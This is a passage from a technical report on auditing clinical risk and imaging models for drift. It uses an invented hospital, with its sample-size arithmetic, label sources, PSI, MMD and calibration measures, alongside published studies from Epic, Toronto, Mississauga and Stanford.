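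The choice of time window can change the result as much as the choice of cut-off. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Of the 5,433 patients with sepsis, 2,253 had an alert at some point, a sensitivity of 41%. When the researchers required the alert and the sepsis to fall within six hours of each other, sensitivity fell to 14.7%, and the median alert came at onset.

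Even the onset time in the label may be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner in a survey about it than on a busy ward, but a gap that long suggests that a model can raise an alert before the labelled onset and still be too late to help.

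The invented hospital has a similar choice, because the ward doctor usually calls the intensive care team some time before a patient's transfer. If the model rescored patients during their stay, the audit should count only scores from before that call.

### Late outcomes, lost patients and a fixed reference set

Patients who have the outcome tend to stay in hospital longer. In the Michigan study, the median time from admission to discharge was 268 hours for patients with sepsis and 86 hours for the rest. If an auditor stopped collecting data on the last day of the quarter and excluded everyone still in hospital, the audit would miss a large share of the late events and the model would appear to overestimate risk. The remedy is to define the audit set by admission date and wait until every patient has either left or reached a fixed limit, such as 30 days. For a model that predicts death within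 six months, the label lag is at least six months.

Some outcomes never reach the hospital's records. Suppose the invented hospital transfers 240 of its 12,000 patients to a larger hospital, and 60 of them deteriorate there. Its records would show 540 events instead of 600, and the O/E ratio would be 0.90 even though the model is still perfectly calibrated. A death register or the receiving hospital can supply some of the missing outcomes. For the rest, the auditor can calculate the ratio twice, first assuming that none of the missing patients deteriorated and then that all of them did. In this example the ratio could be anywhere from 0.90 to 1.30. That range is too wide to support any decision, so the hospital would have to trace those patients first.

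Alongside the fresh sample, it helps to keep a fixed reference set of a few hundred cases from launch, stored with their inputs, the model's original outputs and the outcome labels. At each audit, the hospital runs the live model on these cases again. A locked model should reproduce its old outputs exactly, so any difference points to a change in the software, the model version or the way data reach the model. The reference set cannot reveal anything about new patients, but it can show whether reviewers have changed how they assign labels. If they reread the same 50 charts each year and find sepsis in more of them, a rise in sepsis in the fresh sample may be partly due to a change in their labeling.

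### How many outcomes the audit needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of patients who had the outcome, not on the number in the audit set. If S is the sensitivity and n the number of patients with the outcome, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

S ± 1.96 × √( S(1 − S) / n )

In the launch quarter, the invented hospital has 600 events and a sensitivity of 67%, so the interval is about 4 percentage points either way. Turned around, the formula gives the number of events needed for a margin of h:

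n = 1.96² × S(1 − S) / h²

A margin of 10 points takes about 85 events and a margin of 5 points takes about 340.

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. For the invented hospital's sensitivity, 100 and 200 events would give margins of error of about 9 and 7 points respectively. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat such rules only as a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and the spread of its predictions. They simulated 100 small validations of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from 0 to about 30% across the validations. Their free software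 package, pmvalsampsize, calculates the sample size needed for each performance measure from the expected event rate, AUROC, calibration and spread of predictions.

The interval for the O/E ratio is easiest to calculate on the logarithmic scale, where the standard error is about √((1 − p)/O). Here O is the number of observed events and p is the share of patients who had one. With 600 events, a ratio of 1 has an interval from 0.92 to 1.08. The invented model has only two risk levels, so its AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom the model did not flag). Specificity is known very precisely, so the margin for the AUROC is about half the margin for sensitivity, or 0.02.

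These margins assume that the hospital knows every patient's outcome. If someone has to read charts to determine outcomes, the sample shrinks quickly. A random sample of 300 charts would include about 15 patients who deteriorated. With so few, the margin rises to 24 points for sensitivity and 0.12 for the AUROC. The interval around an O/E ratio of 1 runs from 0.61 to 1.64, so this audit could miss a ratio of 0.67, as in the concept drift quarter.

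One remedy is to sample flagged and unflagged patients separately, for instance 150 charts from each group, and weight the results. The flagged charts would then contain about 30 events and the unflagged charts about 3. Without weights, the estimated sensitivity would be 30/33, or 91%, far above the true 67%, because the sample overrepresents flagged patients. The auditor therefore weights each chart by the size of its group divided by the number of charts read from it. The weight is 2,000/150, or 13.3, for a flagged chart and 10,000/150, or 66.7, for an unflagged chart. The weighted estimates are 400 caught and 200 missed events, which gives a sensitivity of 67%. Calibration and AUROC calculated from such a sample need the same weights.

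The weights remove the bias but do not make the estimate more precise. Let TP be the estimated number of events the model caught and FN the number it missed. For a group of N patients of whom the auditor reads m charts and finds a share q with the outcome, the variance of the estimated number of events is N² × q(1 − q)/m. The variance of the sensitivity is then approximately

[ FN² × Var(TP) + TP² × Var(FN) ] / (TP + FN)⁴

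With 150 charts from each group, the margin is 26 points, slightly wider than with 300 charts drawn at random. The estimate depends almost entirely on the three events expected among the unflagged charts. If the reviewers found two, the estimated sensitivity would be 75%, and if they found four, it would be 60%. In about one audit in twenty, they would find none and estimate the sensitivity at 100%.

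| Charts read | Expected events found | Margin for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All 12,000 | 600 | 4 points |
| 300 at random | 15 | 24 points |
| 150 flagged, 150 unflagged | 33 | 26 points |
| 67 flagged, 233 unflagged (the best split of 300) | 18 | 23 points |
| All 2,000 flagged, 150 unflagged | 403 | 25 points |
| All 2,000 flagged, 1,000 unflagged | 420 | 10 points |

The last two rows follow the design in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026), in which reviewers read the charts of every patient an algorithm flags and of a random sample of the rest. This design suits algorithms that flag few patients. The paper's example is an algorithm for detecting the return of breast cancer among 3,336 patients, with a planned sample of 125 to 175 charts from those it did not flag. The paper's formula for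 the variance of FN also contains the factor (1 − m/N), which shrinks to zero as the sample approaches all the unflagged patients. The factor is correct for describing one particular quarter, but a hospital that wants to know whether the model's performance has changed should leave it out, because results vary by chance between quarters even when every chart is read.

Tang and colleagues also offer a refinement that starts with a pilot sample and then draws more charts from the unflagged patients most likely to be missed cases. In their simulations, it helped when missed cases were concentrated in certain risk ranges and did little otherwise. It would not help the invented hospital, where every unflagged patient has the same 2% risk, but most real models give unflagged patients a range of scores. *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025) compares random, stratified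 and more targeted sampling in a simulated chart review. A small review is often enough to estimate positive predictive value, since reviewing the 150 flagged charts alone gives an estimate of 20%, give or take 6 points.

### Where outcome labels come from

The easiest labels to collect are events the hospital already records, such as deaths and transfers, and for these an audit can usually cover every patient. Reviewers at the hypothetical hospital only have to check which transfers were unplanned. Diagnosis codes are also easy to collect, but they change with coding habits. A disease registry, in which trained staff enter cases using common definitions, is more consistent, but its data often arrive months later and it covers only certain diseases.

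A database query that applies a clinical definition needs to be checked against charts that include enough real cases. Dutta and colleagues confirmed their sepsis queries on 35 randomly chosen records. Sepsis-3 applied to 2.9% of encounters, so if the 35 came from all encounters, about one would have been a sepsis case. A check like this can reveal that a query labels many patients without sepsis as septic, but it can hardly show how many cases the query misses.

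Chart review by clinicians is the usual standard. Tang and colleagues assume that it is always right, but reviewers disagree, so at least some charts need two independent readers and a third to settle differences. The readers should not know the model's score, because a high score might persuade them that a patient was sicker than the rest of the chart suggests.

For models that read medical images, the label is often the radiologist's report. If the radiologist saw the model's result before writing the report, the report is partly a copy of the prediction, and the audit will overstate how well the two agree. A biopsy is more independent, but doctors mainly order biopsies when a scan looks suspicious. Cancers that both the model and the radiologist missed therefore stay out of the audit until they cause symptoms, which makes the model's sensitivity look higher than it is. This is partial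 verification bias, the subject of Tang and colleagues' paper. Sampling charts at random cannot fix it if no chart records the missed cancers, so the audit needs later scans or a link to a cancer registry to find them.

Language models can read the notes of every patient in a quarter, which would remove the shortage of events, but even a low error rate can distort the audit. If a language model found 95% of the true deteriorations in the invented hospital's notes and wrongly labelled 2% of the other patients as having deteriorated, it would correctly label 570 of the 600 events but also add 228 false ones from the 11,400 patients who stayed well. The audit would count 798 events, for an O/E ratio of 1.33, and the risk model's sensitivity would seem to fall from 67% to 52%, even though neither the risk model nor the patients had changed.

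If the hospital knows both error rates, it can correct the count in each risk group:

true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here sensitivity and specificity describe the language model's labelling. The model labels 3.86% of unflagged patients as having had the event, and the formula corrects this to the true rate of 2%. But an error of half a percentage point in the assumed specificity would shift the estimate of missed events by about 54, when the true number is 200. To know the specificity that precisely, the hospital would have to check about 3,000 charts.

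A hospital can save work by using the language model as a first filter and having people read every chart it labels positive. In the example, reviewers would read 798 charts, discard the 228 errors and keep 570 true events. The O/E ratio would be 0.95, and the risk model's sensitivity would be 67% if the language model misses events equally often in flagged and unflagged patients. A random sample of the other 11,202 charts can show whether the language model misses many more events than expected. The sample has to be large, because even if 300 sampled charts contain no events, the rate across the 11,202 could still be as high as 1%, or about 110 events.

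The notes may mention the risk score itself ("flagged by the deterioration model, reviewed by nurse"), and a language model that picks up such phrases will give flagged patients the label more often. The vendor may also update the language model between audits. Comparing its labels on the fixed reference set with labels that people assigned will show, at each audit, whether its error rates have changed.

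### Auditing tools that write text

A tool that drafts notes or summaries gives no probability to compare with an outcome, so reviewers have to label its output by comparing the text with its source. The hospital has to keep the unedited draft, the tool's version and instructions, and the source, which is the recording for a tool that listens to consultations. Reviewers with only the finished note can spot a statement that contradicts the rest of the chart, but they cannot tell whether the tool left out a symptom that the patient mentioned. If the vendor deletes recordings after a few days, the hospital has to draw its sample before then.

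Suppose the invented hospital also uses a language model to draft a discharge summary for each of its 12,000 admissions. Two clinicians independently check 300 random drafts against the record and mark every unsupported statement, wrong fact and important omission. They mark an error as serious if it could change the patient's treatment, as a wrong drug dose could. The auditor then counts drafts with at least one serious error, rather than individual errors, because several errors in one draft often have the same cause. If 15 drafts have one, the rate is 5%, give or take 2.5 points.

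When reviewers find no serious error among m drafts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/m. With 300 drafts, that is 1%, or up to 120 patients a quarter. Sampling more heavily from cases where errors are more likely, such as long stays or consultations through an interpreter, finds more errors for the same effort, but estimating the overall rate then requires the same weights as in chart review. The sample should also cover many clinicians, since drafts for one doctor tend to resemble each other.

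The number of corrections clinicians make before signing is easier to collect, but it is a poor substitute because few corrections may mean either that the drafts are good or that busy doctors sign without reading them. A second language model can check every draft and pass the doubtful ones to people, as with outcome labels, but somebody still has to read a random sample of the drafts it approved. Auditors can plant known errors in copies of some drafts and count how many the checker and the human reviewers catch. If they catch only half, the true error rate is probably about twice the rate they report.

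The fixed reference set for a summarisation tool consists of stored sources that the tool summarises again at each audit. The same language model can word a summary differently each time, so the hospital can't expect identical text. It can run each source several times at launch to learn how much the error count varies by chance, and compare later audits with that range.

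## What can an audit detect before patient outcomes are known?

If the invented hospital follows its patients for up to 30 days, an auditor cannot finish scoring the model until a month after the quarter ends. The model's inputs and outputs are available from the first day, so the auditor can compare them with those of the launch quarter to find a broken data feed, a changed mix of patients or a changed number of alerts. These checks do not measure accuracy. An auditor may find a large change in the inputs that has not made the predictions worse, or find no change in the inputs even though the predictions have become badly wrong.

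### Missing and late inputs

The simplest check uses the prediction log. For each input, the auditor counts the scores calculated without a value and checks how old the latest value was when the model ran. Checking each ward separately is useful because a failed connection may affect only one. In Kopanitsa's four systems, worsening calibration was much more strongly associated with missing and late data than with patient demographics.

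Missing values cause errors because the software has to replace them with something. In the Perth admission model, Williams and colleagues set the time since a patient's last admission to three years wherever the field was blank. That is sensible for people who have never been admitted, but if the link to the admission history failed, every patient would appear to have been out of hospital for three years. This input influenced the model's predictions more than any other.

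Suppose the invented hospital's laboratory results start to arrive late, and the model treats a missing result as normal. Of the 2,000 high-risk patients, 500 now get a predicted risk of 2%, although they are as sick as before. The ward receives 1,500 alerts instead of 2,000, which staff could mistake for a quarter with healthier patients. The outcomes later show that sensitivity was 50% and the O/E ratio was 1.18. A count of missing results would have revealed the fault within a day or two.

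More complete data can also be a problem. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Its most predictive input was the reason for the appointment, which staff left out for 13% to 15% of appointments between 2015 and 2019 but only 5% to 6% later. In a 13-month silent test on 5,882 appointments, the model's AUROC was 0.61, down from 0.65 at validation. The researchers attribute part of the fall to drift. Other things also changed, such as the share of prostate scans, so the effect of better record-keeping alone is unclear.

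### The population stability index

To compare one variable between two periods, an auditor can sort its values into categories and calculate the population stability index (PSI). If q is the share of launch patients in a category and p the share of recent patients, then

PSI = sum over all categories of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

The index is 0 when the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. It works for an input such as age or for the model's risk groups. The calculation below is for the quarter in which a neighbouring hospital closed and sicker patients arrived.

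| Risk group | Launch share (q) | New share (p) | p − q | ln(p / q) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2%) | 83.3% | 66.7% | −0.167 | −0.223 | 0.037 |
| High (20%) | 16.7% | 33.3% | 0.167 | 0.693 | 0.116 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.153 |

Many users treat an index of 0.25 as the point at which a model needs rebuilding. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace this threshold to Lewis's 1994 work on credit scoring. In his example, a lender doesn't need to act when the index is below 0.10, should investigate between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model above 0.25. These bands don't account for sample size or the harm a wrong prediction does. In the invented hospital, the index was only 0.15 even though the number of alerts had doubled.

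Small samples push the index up by chance. When nothing has changed, its expected value is roughly (B − 1)/n, where B is the number of categories and n the number of recent patients. With ten categories, that is about 0.09 for a ward with 100 admissions but less than 0.001 for a hospital with 12,000. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 people from an unchanged population, sorted into ten categories, and the index reached the 0.25 cut-off in 24% of them. When they simulated a real shift with a true index of 0.1, the index reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. They count the last result against the cut-off too, which seems a little unfair, since a good estimate of 0.1 should fall below 0.25. Whether a true index of 0.1 matters depends on the model, so no general cut-off can determine it.

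If a diagnosis code did not exist at launch, q is 0 and the formula fails, so the auditor has to merge such codes into a broader group first.

At the Perth hospital, Williams and colleagues found a PSI above 0.25 for the presenting complaint in all but one quarter from 2018 to 2023. Mean age rose by 1.7 years over the same period, but the PSI for age stayed below 0.02. The model's performance fell mostly between 2020 and 2022. An alarm on the presenting complaint would therefore have been on almost from the start, and the hospital could not have used it to tell when performance began to fall.

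### Does the shift matter to the model?

A statistical test calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if nothing had changed. With enough patients, that probability is very low for almost any difference. In the invented hospital, which has 12,000 admissions each quarter, a rise in the high-risk share from 16.7% to 17.6% is significant at the usual 5% level, though it adds only about 113 alerts a quarter, or little more than one a day. *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* also warns that classic tests on large datasets pick up differences with no clinical meaning. Testing many inputs adds to the problem, since about five of every 100 unchanged inputs will look significant by chance. Repeating the tests every week or month also produces more chance findings.

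An auditor therefore needs to measure the size of the shift as well as a p-value. In the test by Potgieter and colleagues, the hospital first decides how far any category's share may move, say 5 percentage points, and then tests whether the true movement exceeds that. The test statistic is the sum of (p − q)²/q, and its critical value depends on the sample size and the number of categories. With a tolerance of 5 points, the hypothetical hospital would ignore the extra alert a day but react to the doubling.

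The size of a shift alone does not show how much it matters, because the model may hardly use the variable. As du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, such measures do not examine the effect of a shift on the predictions. They also cannot distinguish a change in the people from a change in how they are measured. Two shifts can also cancel each other out, so that the average predicted risk stays the same while individual predictions change.

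*AEGIS*, a framework for governing medical AI that changes after approval, gives every input equal weight when it measures drift. It applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to each input and corrects for the number of tests. It then calculates the share of inputs that have shifted. A share between 30% and 70% counts as minor drift, and a share above 90% as major. These limits are based on the variation seen in a stable period, which is a better basis than a rule of thumb from banking. But if one of twenty inputs fails completely, the share is only 5%, which is too low to count as even minor drift, even if the model depends mainly on that input.

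For the US veterans' risk score, Kolla and colleagues compared each input's shift with its importance by plotting its standardised mean difference (the change in its mean divided by its standard deviation) against its odds ratio in the model. Nineteen inputs had shifted noticeably between 2016 and 2020, including office visits, telehealth use, hospital admissions and albumin results. Diagnoses and prescriptions had hardly changed. The plot is useful but does not identify the causes of drift, since the drift persisted when they left out the shifted inputs.

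For a logistic regression, the auditor can also multiply the change in an input's average by its coefficient. Suppose an input has an odds ratio of 1.5, and the share of patients who have it rises from 10% to 15%. The standardised difference is 0.15, above the threshold of 0.1 that Kolla and colleagues used. The coefficient is ln(1.5), or 0.41, so the average log-odds rise by 0.41 × 0.05, or 0.02. This raises the odds by 2%, which few hospitals would consider important. For a more complicated model, the auditor can take the patients from launch, change only that input to match the new data, run the model again and count how many patients cross the alert threshold.

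An auditor who filters inputs by the size of their shift before considering their importance can miss a change in a model's most predictive input, as the MRI model illustrates. Its most predictive input was the recorded reason for the appointment, and the share of appointments with that field blank fell from 14% to 5.5%. If the auditor sorts appointments only by whether staff recorded a reason, this fall gives a PSI of 0.09, which is customarily read as needing no action.

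A shift can also be hard to see until the raw data are combined the way the model combines them. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* added random noise to glucose sensor readings. Such noise leaves the average reading about the same but creates sharp drops between consecutive readings. The model treated sharp drops as a sign of approaching low blood sugar, so it predicted low blood sugar too often.

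### Comparing whole records

Checks on single variables miss changes in how the variables are related. Suppose half of all patients are over 70 and half have a fast pulse, and at launch these are mostly the same people. Later, the proportions are unchanged, but age and pulse are no longer related. The PSI is 0 for both variables, although a model that relies on their combination now receives quite different patients.

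A domain classifier can find such a change. The auditor labels the launch records "old" and the recent ones "new", trains a second model on part of them to tell the two apart, and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, its AUROC is about 0.5. In Perth, such a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.701 when separating visits in 2016 and 2017 from visits in the following six years. The inputs that contribute most to the classifier's predictions suggest what has changed. The auditor should first remove anything that only reveals the date, such as a record number or a software version. Otherwise, the AUROC will be close to 1 for no clinical reason.

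Unlike a p-value, this AUROC does not become more extreme just because the sample is larger. But it can look low even when drift has a large effect. In the quarter with data drift, alerts doubled, yet a classifier using only the risk group would reach an AUROC of 0.58.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two groups of records without training a classifier. It needs a function k that gives the similarity of any two records, typically close to 1 for near-identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

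MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If both groups come from the same distribution, records from different groups are on average as similar as records from the same group, and MMD² is 0. For the invented hospital, let k be 1 for two patients in the same risk group and 0 otherwise. The probability that two patients are in the same risk group is 0.722 for two launch patients, 0.556 for two patients from the data drift quarter, and 0.611 for one of each. MMD² is therefore 0.722 + 0.556 − 2 × 0.611, or 0.056.

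That number is hard for a clinician to interpret, so auditors usually convert it to a p-value. They mix the old and new records, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a value at least as large. Like any p-value, the result depends on sample size.

### Testing the model's outputs

An image or a long record contains thousands of numbers, which makes it hard to compare old and new data directly. An audit can instead compare the deployed model's outputs on the two sets of data. This comparison usefully ignores shifts that do not change any predictions, but it may also miss a new disease that the model scores as normal.

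Black box shift estimation uses the same outputs to estimate how common the outcome has become. It assumes label shift, so the model's sensitivity and its false-positive rate (the share of patients without the outcome whom it flags) are the same as at launch, and

outcome share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

At launch, the hypothetical hospital's model had a sensitivity of 66.7% and a false-positive rate of 14.0%. In the bad winter, it flagged 19.3% of patients. From these rates, the formula gives an outcome share of 10%, or 1,200 events, which is the number that later occurred. The PSI for the same quarter was 0.005, which would normally be considered stable.

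If the assumption is wrong, the estimate can be absurd.

| Quarter | Patients flagged | Events, if each risk group's rate is unchanged | Events, if only label shift has occurred | Events observed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2,000 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Data drift | 4,000 | 960 | 4,400 | 960 |
| Label shift | about 2,320 | about 657 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Concept drift | 2,000 | 600 | 600 | 400 |

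An auditor cannot tell from the outputs alone which of the two estimates to believe. Knowing that it is winter, or that a neighboring hospital has closed, helps more than any statistic in choosing between them.

The table also shows both errors that a label-free check can make. In the quarter with data drift, a test on 12,000 patients would certainly detect a change, although the model was still calibrated. A hospital that retrained the model in response would be taking a risk without any benefit.

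The more serious error is missing the concept drift that followed the new treatment protocol. PSI and MMD are both 0, a domain classifier scores 0.5, and the model flags the same 2,000 patients. In a real hospital, a new protocol might also change other data, such as the number of orders for a drug, but an audit can detect this only if the model uses those orders as an input or the auditor collects them. AEGIS has a proxy check for concept drift, but its designers consider it inconclusive without outcome labels.

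It therefore makes sense to get outcome labels sooner after a drift alarm. In the invented hospital, reviewers could read 150 flagged charts as soon as those patients' outcomes are known. If only the mix of patients had changed, they would find that about 20% of those patients had deteriorated. Audits are still needed when there is no alarm.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards between 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, their model used 91 inputs, such as laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports, to estimate the risk that a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. They trained it on admissions up to 2018 and simulated its use afterwards, so no clinician acted on the predictions. To choose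 a drift test, they added artificial shifts to the data and compared several methods. The best method applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's outputs.

The test found shifts between age groups, between patients who came from nursing homes or other acute hospitals and those who did not, and between community and academic hospitals, but not between men and women. It also found no shift when two hospitals switched to a high-sensitivity troponin test in 2015, the kind of change textbooks warn about. At another hospital, it did find shifts when doctors ordered different numbers of BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for clots) blood tests. It found no shift for the pandemic as a whole, but when the researchers moved a 14-day window through the data, it found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

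Some of the shifts coincided with large drops in AUROC. It fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease when BNP and D-dimer testing changed, by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system when BNP testing changed, and by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases when D-dimer testing changed. When the researchers moved a model from community to academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older and rose by 0.07 for younger patients.

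The performance losses in single disease groups are less certain than the reported spread suggests. The researchers measured that spread by training the model five times from different random starting points, which leaves out chance variation between patients, and some of the groups may be small. They reported discrimination, sensitivity and positive predictive value but not calibration, which is the first measure to deteriorate in most long follow-ups.

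They then used the drift test to decide when to update the model. The best version updated when the p-value fell below 0.01 in a sample of 1,000 encounters, and learned from the previous 60 days of data. It did better than updating at fixed intervals. The update still needed outcome labels, and the 60-day window partly allows for their late arrival. The reported gain over a locked model during the pandemic is 0.44 of AUROC, which is hard to believe. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model would have had to score 0.56 or less, but it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups that Subasri and colleagues list for 2019 and 2020. An improvement is plausible, but its reported size is probably a mistake. The researchers also seem to have tuned the update settings on the same 18 months in which they measured the benefit, which would make the benefit look larger than it is.

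### Chest X-rays in Mississauga

An earlier experiment at a nearby hospital group showed that drift test results and overall performance do not always change together. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from 2016 to 2020 and a model that detects 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They used MMD to compare images from different months in three ways. The first test compared the images after an autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise images, had reduced each one to 512 numbers. The second compared the model's 14 outputs, and the third compared both together.

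The combined test detected the change brought by COVID-19 after some delay, but the AUROC averaged over all findings barely changed. This can be read as a success for the drift test or as a false alarm. The shift was real, since radiologists could plainly see the new pattern on the images. But the model still detected the 14 findings it was trained on about as well as before, at least according to labels that software had extracted from the radiologists' reports. Kore and colleagues stress that a change in the inputs can also make such labels less reliable, so a steady AUROC does not prove that the model still performs well.

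They also made artificial shifts by adding patients of one type to samples of 4,000 images. The overall AUROC again stayed fairly stable for most shifts. When they added patients from one hospital site, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, while results for individual findings changed more. An auditor using performance figures to detect drift should therefore look at each finding separately, although those figures will be noisier.

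The sensitivity of the drift tests also varied with age group and sample size. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in patients aged 65 and over, and the researchers could not explain why. When they added men, 4,000 images were enough to detect a 40% enrichment, but with 500 images the p-value never fell below 0.1. A small radiology department might need months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays, and some outcome labels would have arrived by then.

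Drift tests are also useful when labels are available, because they can detect a change in the mix of patients. Suppose an audit always uses scans from 90 men and 10 women, because that was once the mix of patients, and the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The audit's error rate is about 9%. If the mix reverses, the true rate rises to about 19%, but the audit will still report about 9% until somebody notices the change.

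### A second opinion on each scan

The Ensemble Monitoring Model, from Stanford University, estimates how far to trust a single prediction, whereas the earlier tests compare groups of patients. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five separate networks to detect bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The networks analyze each scan alongside the hospital's commercial product, and the monitor reports how many agree with the product. The monitor needs no access to the product's workings, which vendors rarely give.

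The researchers tested it on 2,919 scans, of which 1,315 showed a bleed. The FDA-cleared commercial product was wrong on 592 of the scans.

| Agreement with the product | Scans | Product wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree | 1,617 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagrees | 1,302 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement between models is clearly informative, but models can also agree and be wrong. The product and all five networks agreed on 138 of the product's errors. Fang and colleagues describe these as a small percentage of cases, and they are under 5% of all scans, but they are 23% of the product's errors. In 117 of them, all six models missed a bleed. (The paper labels these cases "ICH negative", which fits its totals only if the label refers to the product's prediction.) Most of these errors involved very faint bleeds or features that look like bleeding, so a radiologist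 who relaxed because all six models agreed would be less careful with some of the hardest scans.

The value of a warning also depends on how common bleeds are. The researchers resampled their data to imitate settings where 30%, 15% or 5% of scans show a bleed. When the product reported a bleed and at least three of the five networks disagreed, a second look was worthwhile at all three rates. At 5%, it improved the accuracy of these predictions by 38% in relative terms, with unnecessary reviews in 0.14% of cases. When the product reported no bleed and all five networks disagreed, a second look was clearly worthwhile only at 30%. At 5%, accuracy improved by 0.41% and unnecessary reviews rose to 1.4%. These gains are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that radiologists correct every error they are warned about.

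The useful measure for an audit is average agreement over weeks or months. Fang and colleagues suggest that a change in this average could reveal a new scanner or a different mix of patients, but they did not test this. The five networks are also locked models, so a new scanner could impair them and lower agreement without affecting the product. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) adds that the monitor needs labelled training data for each new use and performed unevenly across sex, age and racial groups.

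Checking whether models agree does not help detect concept drift. If the invented hospital trained five extra risk models on its launch data, all five would still predict a risk of about 20% for high-risk patients after the new protocol had cut their actual risk to 10%. They would agree with the deployed model on nearly every patient, even though all six would be overestimating the risk for this group.

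## How does an audit show that a model's accuracy or calibration has fallen, and why?

Once a quarter's outcome labels are available, an auditor can compare each prediction with what happened to the patient. The usual measures are sensitive to different kinds of change, and some stay level or improve while the predictions get worse. Finding the cause is harder, because a broken data feed, sicker patients and a new treatment can all change the same measure.

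### What each measure misses

Two changes at the invented hospital illustrate the differences. In the first, better nursing halves every patient's risk, so 1% of low-risk patients and 10% of high-risk patients deteriorate. In the second, which is the concept drift quarter, a new treatment protocol cuts the rate to 10% in the high-risk group only. The model still predicts 2% and 20% in both cases.

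| Measure | Launch | Risk halved for everyone | Concept drift (high-risk group only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| O/E ratio | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.00 | −0.77 | −0.46 |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
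| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The AUROC stays at 0.76 when every risk halves, so an audit that reported only AUROC would pass a model that predicts twice as many events as occur. Similarly, the ovarian tumour model ADNEX ranked tumours well in the data that Van Calster and colleagues used in 2024, with an AUROC of 0.91, but 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted.

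Sensitivity does not measure false alarms, and it depends on the mix of patients. In the quarter with data drift it rose from 67% to 83%, although the model's estimate for each patient was no better. Positive predictive value depends on how common the outcome is. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) simulated a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 85% and cut the share of positive cases from 50% to 5%. Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy changed by at most 0.01, but the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, fell by 0.49. With that sensitivity and specificity, the same cut in positive cases lowers positive predictive value from 85% to 23%.

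Some auditors therefore divide positive predictive value by the outcome rate, which gives the "lift". For the US veterans' risk score that Kolla and colleagues studied, positive predictive value fell between 2016 and 2020 but lift stayed at about 4.8, so the patients it flagged still had nearly five times the average risk. Lift is only a partial remedy, because in the invented hospital's bad winter it would fall from 4.0 to 3.4 even though sensitivity and AUROC did not change.

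The O/E ratio covers only the total. The calibration intercept and slope come from this logistic regression:

ln(odds of the event) = a + b × ln(predicted odds)

The auditor finds the intercept by fixing b at 1 and estimating a. The ratio of actual to predicted odds is then e^a, which is 0.63 in the concept drift quarter. The auditor finds the slope by estimating a and b together and reporting b. This second fit also gives a value of a, −1.26 in the same quarter, so an audit report has to state which intercept it uses. Because the intercept and slope describe a straight line, they can miss curved patterns of error. A model that predicts too high for patients at moderate risk and too low for those at low or high risk can still have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1.

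The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It covers ranking and calibration together, but it also falls when events become rarer. In the concept drift quarter it improves from 0.043 to 0.033, although the model now doubles the risk of every patient it flags. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by comparing the model with a forecast that gives every patient the average risk:

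scaled Brier score = 1 − (model's Brier score / Brier score of the average forecast)

It falls from 0.09 at launch to −0.02, so predicting 3.3% for everybody would now be slightly more accurate than using the model.

Net benefit measures whether acting on the model does more good than harm. If t is the lowest risk at which the hospital thinks a nurse's check is worthwhile, TP the number of correct alerts, FP the number of false ones and N the number of patients, then

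net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

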